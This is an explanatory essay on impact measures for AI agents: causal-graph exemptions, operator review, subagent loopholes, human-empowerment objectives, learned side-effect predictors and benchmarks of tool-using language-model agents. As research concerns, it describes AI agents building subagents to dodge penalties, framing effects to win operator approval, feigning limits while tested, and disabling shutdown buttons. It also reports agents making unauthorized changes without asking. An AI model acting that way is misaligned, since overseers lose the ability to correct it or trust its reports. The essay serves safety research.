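Suppose people ask an AI to paint all cars pink with as little impact as possible. The owners will notice and tell their friends. Nobody wants the AI to prevent this by interfering with the owners' eyesight, so the designers might not count the consequences of completing the task as impact. But the AI could then use pink paint made of microscopic machines that copy themselves and consume the owners.

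Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which, to decide which effects the agent may undo. The agent must leave alone whatever the goal state causes, but it may reverse its other effects. For example, a rescued vase stays whole because of the rescue, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent can close a front door it opened to go shopping, because the open door was only a means to the shopping.

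The same graph could handle the paint example if designers used it to decide which effects to exempt. People notice because the car is pink, whereas the machines copy themselves because of how they are built. A nuclear power plant is a harder case. If shutting it down releases radioactivity, the graph would exempt the release, because it follows from the completed task just as the owners' surprise follows from the pink paint. Lindner and colleagues also say that nobody has extended the method to tasks without a distinct goal state.

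Another possible rule exempts only the effects that most ways of doing the task have in common. If the task is to paint a car pink, the rule exempts the owner noticing, which most ways of painting it cause, but not the owner being consumed, which very few cause. The rule requires some way of counting the possible methods. It also gives the wrong answer for the power plant if most ways of shutting it down release some radioactivity, because it would exempt that release when people would want the AI to do better than usual.

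Designers also cannot use size to separate acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones. A cure for cancer would raise the world's population and cut hospitals' income, which are much larger changes than a small radioactive leak. People would accept those changes because they think the cure is worth it. Which consequences to permit therefore depends on human values, but the main appeal of an impact measure was that designers would not have to specify those values.

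This argument is strong against a general rule but weaker against a short list of exemptions for one task. If the task is to cure cancer, designers might need to exempt only a few consequences, such as people feeling healthier, living longer and using more resources. The AI would then minimise all other effects. Writing such a list requires some judgement about values, but much less than describing every possible harm.

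### Asking the operators

An impact measure could also be useful without deciding which effects are acceptable. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the AI treat a high penalty as a sign to ask its designer for feedback, especially when the penalty conflicts with the task reward. The AI could list the predicted effects of a plan in order of size and let people approve or reject them. In the chemical plant, the operators would see 10 tonnes of oxygen for one reaction and 2 tonnes of poison for the other, and could choose the oxygen.

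A non-indexical measure suits this purpose if it compares the expected value of each variable separately, because those differences already form a list. The published formula compares whole combinations of values, so it gives one number that doesn't show which variable changed. Either way, the operators would see only the effects that the variables cover and the AI can predict.

The length of the list is also a problem. If ten people can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, they can look at 440 effects a day and would miss a catastrophe ranked 1,000th. The AI could learn from their answers which large changes people tend to object to, and move those up the list. If 1% of large changes matter, even a crude learner could use size as a warning sign. But what it learned from simple plans might not apply to the plans of a more capable AI, which could include kinds of harm that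 nobody had labelled.

If the operators' approval removes an effect from the penalty, a plan scores higher when they approve, so the AI has a reason to describe its effects in a way that wins approval. To prevent this, designers would have to make the AI indifferent to whether the operators approve, while still making it act on their answer.

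## Can a measure limit power without pointing at one agent?

A non-indexical measure misses power that an agent holds but does not use, while attainable utility can detect such power in only one agent. The AI that works out the passwords to a country's power grid shows both gaps if it can also build a helper.

| Event | Measure of world variables | Attainable utility of the first AI |
|---|---|---|
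| The AI learns the passwords | nothing | a gain in ability |
| The helper learns the passwords and won't share them | nothing | nothing |
| The helper blacks out the country | a large change | nothing, if the helper keeps the AI's own ability steady |

Neither measure registers the helper's power before the helper uses it. Researchers have proposed several fixes, supported mostly by arguments and proofs, with a few gridworld experiments.

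### Does impact happen to the world or to people?

Alex Turner thinks measures of world variables start from a mistaken idea of impact. In his account, an event has a big impact on someone if it greatly changes how well they can get what they want. This requires something in the world to change, but most changes make no difference to anyone.

Rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously, but nobody would have reason to care. Losing a key changes almost nothing in the world but can ruin someone's day. Turner's first proposal, whitelisting, scored changes from one kind of object to another, such as a vase turning into shards. A lost key is still a key, so whitelisting scores its loss as zero.

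Turner also argues that people don't judge impact by changes in their ontology, the set of things they believe the world contains. If they did, their judgements should depend on that ontology, but a person who had no idea what anything was made of would presumably be just as pleased with a $20,000 bonus. If people instead judged by one fixed ontology, someone who became convinced that love is only particles should still know which events are a big deal. Turner once went through a crisis of this kind and could not tell. He explains that he no longer knew whether anything was worth wanting, so he couldn't judge how events affected his ability to get it.

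This evidence is introspective, and some of it comes from one person. It concerns what people mean by "a big deal", and a penalty can be useful without matching that meaning. Armstrong and Levinstein treat changed variables as signs that an AI is gaining power, which doesn't require measuring how much each change matters to people.

Turner's argument also raises a problem for attainable utility. If impact is a change in what people can achieve, the AI's own ability to achieve things is only a proxy for impact. Armstrong's subagents exploit this because they leave the AI's ability unchanged while the people around it may lose theirs.

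### Counting the agent and its creations together

The most direct repair is to penalize the joint ability of the agent and anything it has built. In Armstrong's grid, this penalty would rise as the subagent approached the red button. But the measure would still refer to one agent, the builder, and calculating it would also require identifying what that agent had built and what those things could do.

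Armstrong doubts that anyone can define this. The subagent in his grid could be a brainless machine that only walks straight ahead or even, as *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* points out, a boulder that the agent sets rolling past the red button. Calculating the pair's ability would then mean working out what would happen if the boulder "decided" to turn south. Physical facts fix the path in both cases, through the boulder's momentum and the machine's program. If the measure includes only what the machine's actual program allows, the machine has no more choice than the boulder. If it also includes other programs, there must be some reason to exclude other momenta.

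*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a causal definition that separates some of these cases. It defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose somebody swaps the effects of the red and blue buttons, and the subagent can find this out. A subagent that plans its route would then turn towards the red button, while the boulder and the brainless machine would carry on as before. Neither would count as an agent, although the machine's builder would have aimed it differently.

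This leaves a loophole for machines that can't adapt. Such machines are usually less dangerous than clever ones, since they can't respond to anything their builder didn't foresee, but a large enough one can still do damage. The measure would also need a reliable model of how each object near the agent would behave if that object's actions had different consequences. Testing the objects directly might not solve this, because a clever subagent might notice the test and act as if it couldn't adapt until the test was over.

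Nayebi avoids the problem of recognizing subagents by controlling how they are created. His multi-step design has an explicit "spawn" action, which starts a new process from given source code, weights or a prompt. The world state includes a list of every running subagent, and each new one inherits all five components of the original agent's goal. This could work for software that can start other programs only through a controlled interface. But an agent that assembled a robot from spare parts, or persuaded somebody to run a program, would create a subagent through ordinary actions, and the list could miss it.

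Nayebi also proves a limit on checking agents after an attacker has modified them. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules for accepting correction, because it would also have to solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A check over a limited number of steps is feasible, but a subagent could wait until the check ended.

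### Goals that anyone can achieve

In the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna proposed auxiliary goals that give reward no matter who achieves them, so the measure doesn't have to identify subagents. The measure is still indexical, because it depends on how much of each reward this agent could bring about.

A subagent affects the penalty only if it achieves one of the auxiliary goals in the rollouts. Suppose the helper would learn the grid's passwords and do nothing with them. If the auxiliary goals concern blackouts, none of them is achieved in the rollouts, so the penalty is zero. Designers could add the goal "somebody learns the passwords", but they would have to know beforehand that passwords mattered. The more this repair relies on what the subagent will actually do, the more it resembles a list of world variables, and it misses unused power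 for the same reason.

Even when the subagent does achieve an auxiliary goal, Armstrong's objection remains that building it may incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the task. In a hypothetical case, a useful plan shifts twenty auxiliary values by 0.05 each, a total of 1. If the subagent could do the same work and shift only one of them, by 0.3, the agent would build the subagent.

### Dropping the comparison with inaction

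A designer could also compare each moment with the one before it instead of with inaction, as the reader Gurkenglas suggested, so that a subagent's damage counts when it happens.

Nayebi's impact penalty, his belief-based extension of attainable utility, works this way. With k auxiliary scores, the formula is

(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|

Here b is the agent's belief about the state S before its move, b′ is its belief after the move and any human reply, and uᵢ gives each state a score between 0 and 1. The baseline is the state just before the move, because the null action in the definition only stands for a world in which nothing changes.

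The printed formula compares the expected values of facts about the world, as "twenty billion questions" does in Armstrong's one-sentence description, but with far fewer variables. It contains no maximum over what the agent could do, so Armstrong's argument about subagents and attainable utility doesn't apply to it. However, the AI could still learn the passwords without a penalty if every uᵢ described the power grid itself.

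The scores can describe abilities, though. Nayebi's main example is 1 if people can still switch the AI off and 0 if they can't. If the AI disabled its off switch, this score would drop immediately, even if nobody ever tried to use the switch. Designers can therefore penalize the loss of that power without calculating everything the AI could achieve.

The objection to this baseline is that it again gives the AI a reason to interfere with what people do. For example, one of ten scores might record whether a cake is whole. If the family is about to eat the cake, the AI gets a penalty of 0.1 for doing nothing and no penalty if all it does is put the cake out of reach.

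The impact penalty by itself would still favour moving the cake, but Nayebi's design ranks deference to people above low impact. The AI has to propose an action and wait for approval, so the family could refuse to let it move the cake. This works as long as they understand what the AI is proposing.

### Measuring what people can do

A measure could also track people's power and leave the AI's out of the formula. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts this with attainable utility, which protects the agent's own options. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and make people's power the AI's whole objective. The AI tries to keep a wide range of possible goals within people's reach, without guessing what they want.

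Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give a revised version. It starts with C(s, g), which is roughly the probability that a person in state s attains goal g if they try, discounted for delay. This depends on how the AI and other people will behave, and on the mistakes the person is likely to make. The person's power, measured in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

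where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably, and Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2.

Suppose a person might want to reach any one of four rooms. If we ignore delay and they can reach whichever room they choose, their power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If somebody locks two of the rooms, it falls to 1 bit. If instead each of the four doors works only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, so their power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

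The power of everyone together is

P(s) = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξI(s))

with the sum running over people h, each with their own I. A larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. At ξ = 1, taking a person's last bit cannot be made up for by giving any amount of power to one other person who also starts with 1 bit. But making two others powerful enough can outweigh it. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, protection against k others requires k to be at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person's last bit against gains for a thousand others therefore takes a ξ of about 10, and against gains for eight billion about 33.

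Another formula combines P over all future moments and penalises uncertainty and large swings over time. The AI favours actions with a high total but doesn't always choose the highest, because the measure may leave out something important about power.

Heitzig and Potham mention another use, closer to an impact measure, in which an AI with some other goal must never let people's long-term power fall below its starting level. They warn that this rule might be impossible to satisfy. For example, if a storm were about to cut people off from their homes, even the best available action might break it.

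A measure of people's power doesn't refer to what one AI could achieve, so delegating an action doesn't exempt it. A person who can't open a door has lost the same options whether the AI locked it or a subagent did. Turner's unreachable stars also wouldn't affect the measure unless somebody had a goal involving them. But applying the measure requires identifying the people, their possible goals and how they would pursue them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deciding who counts as human could become a problem. They also worry that training could produce a convenient but false model of people, in which the AI appears to empower them when it doesn't.

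Unused power is still a problem, because C depends on what the AI will do, not on what it could do. If the AI could use the grid's passwords to cut a person off from three of their four goals but doesn't intend to, the person's measured power stays at 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest a modification that would help, though they propose it to keep people from depending too much on the AI. The AI would assume a small chance that it will turn into an agent that acts at random or tries to minimize people's power. If that chance were 1%, the person would attain each of the three threatened goals with probability 0.99, and their power would be about 1.98 bits. The AI would then have a small reason not to acquire the passwords.

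The AI may also gain more power than the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that does research and reports its findings, some of which only it can understand. They question whether this matters if people's power is growing too. Since the AI's help gives people power, the AI has a reason to protect itself. In their model, it usually disables a button that would destroy it. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless people seem too likely to press the button or rely too heavily on the AI's help. The AI might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people reach their goals.

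The experimental evidence comes from a single gridworld with one robot and one simulated person, where a locked door blocks the person's way. In all five training runs reported by Heitzig and Potham, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour, but the experiment does not test whether it would restrain the robot, because the robot had no competing task and could not build a subagent. The 2026 version adds proofs but no experiments.

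It also matters whose power the AI measures. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's influence and recorded what happened to a bystander. They define influence as the information that a person's actions carry about later states. If a bystander turns left or right equally often and each choice leads to a different room, their influence is 1 bit. If the assistant moves boxes so that both choices lead to the same room, their influence is zero.

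The assistants left the bystander with less influence than a reference assistant did in 27% to 96% of the generated gridworlds, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues add that a measure of reachability can miss this loss, because the bystander may still end up in a room even though their own choices no longer affect whether they do. A total that covers everyone, such as P, would count the bystander, provided the AI's model included them. The user and the bystander followed fixed policies in these experiments, whereas real people might find ways round the assistant.

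### Learning which changes people mind

Designers could train a system to predict whether people would call a change problematic, instead of writing a formula. The AI would then avoid any change the predictor flagged. Nobody has found a clean definition of low impact, and learning from examples has a better record than writing rules by hand and fits more easily into existing systems. If its predictions were uncertain, the predictor could err on the side of caution and flag many harmless changes.

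A learned measure needn't refer to one agent, because people could object to a helper knowing the grid's passwords just as they could object to an AI knowing them, even if no listed variable had changed. But they would first have to find out about the passwords, and the training examples would have to include enough cases of hidden power for the predictor to recognize new ones.

Yudkowsky answers that designers might not understand what the predictor had learned. It could follow some odd rule that matches people's judgements in training but fails once the AI has more options, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. The AI's search for good plans makes this worse by favouring harmful plans that the predictor wrongly accepts. If the predictor accepts one harmful plan in a thousand, an AI that considers a million harmful plans will find about a thousand that pass. Yudkowsky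 also expects a predictor strict enough to catch every disaster to raise too many false alarms for people to check.

He thinks an explicit definition would be useful even if the AI learns low impact from examples. If low impact has a simple core that people can understand, designers could check whether the predictor had learned it. The case for learning is strongest if no such core exists, but then designers have no independent standard for judging the predictor.

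Designers also have to decide whether the task or a learned penalty takes priority. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, in which an agent learns a penalty from feedback but puts its task first. It reduces side effects only as far as it can without exceeding an allowed loss in task performance. If the best plan is worth 100 on the task and the allowed loss is 5, the agent rejects a much safer plan worth 90. The paper itself reverses this order, so that the agent first rules out plans that would do unacceptable harm to the people it looks after, then pursues its own goal among the remaining plans.

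### What language-model agents use

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied side effects in agents built on language models by testing finished systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized. If the user asked the agent to cancel one meeting and it cancelled the whole series, the extra cancellation counted as a side effect.

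The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two completed similar shares of the tasks. The models did worst on ambiguous requests. They were instructed to ask if a request was unclear, but in 38.8% of these tasks they changed something without asking.

This score is indexical because it covers only changes made through the agent's own tool calls. It compares those changes with a list of permissions written for the task, so it needs no inaction baseline. It doesn't measure how much harm a change did. A permission list is practical for office software, where a program can log every change, but nobody could write one for everything an agent might affect in the wider world.

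Other methods block actions before they happen. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes guards that give each tool call only the permissions it needs, or that stop calls whose effects would be hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, lets tool providers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only advisory. The paper instead trains small models not to produce harmful actions. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant in ambiguous cases absent from training.

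According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), reinforcement learning after a language model's initial training often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. This penalty measures how far the model's choices have shifted, not what effects they have. A familiar command that deletes a company's files could therefore receive a low penalty, while an unusual but harmless reply could receive a high one.

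*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is closer to the research on impact measures. It generalizes attainable utility to other scoring functions, which could in principle include a score based on world variables, and calibrates the weight on the penalty. Nayebi suggests computing his impact penalty from distances between a language model's internal representations, but he gives proofs and no experiments. He expects agents that use tools for hours at a time to need richer training data than chats of about 4,000 tokens. None of these works reports training a language-model agent with a non-indexical impact penalty.
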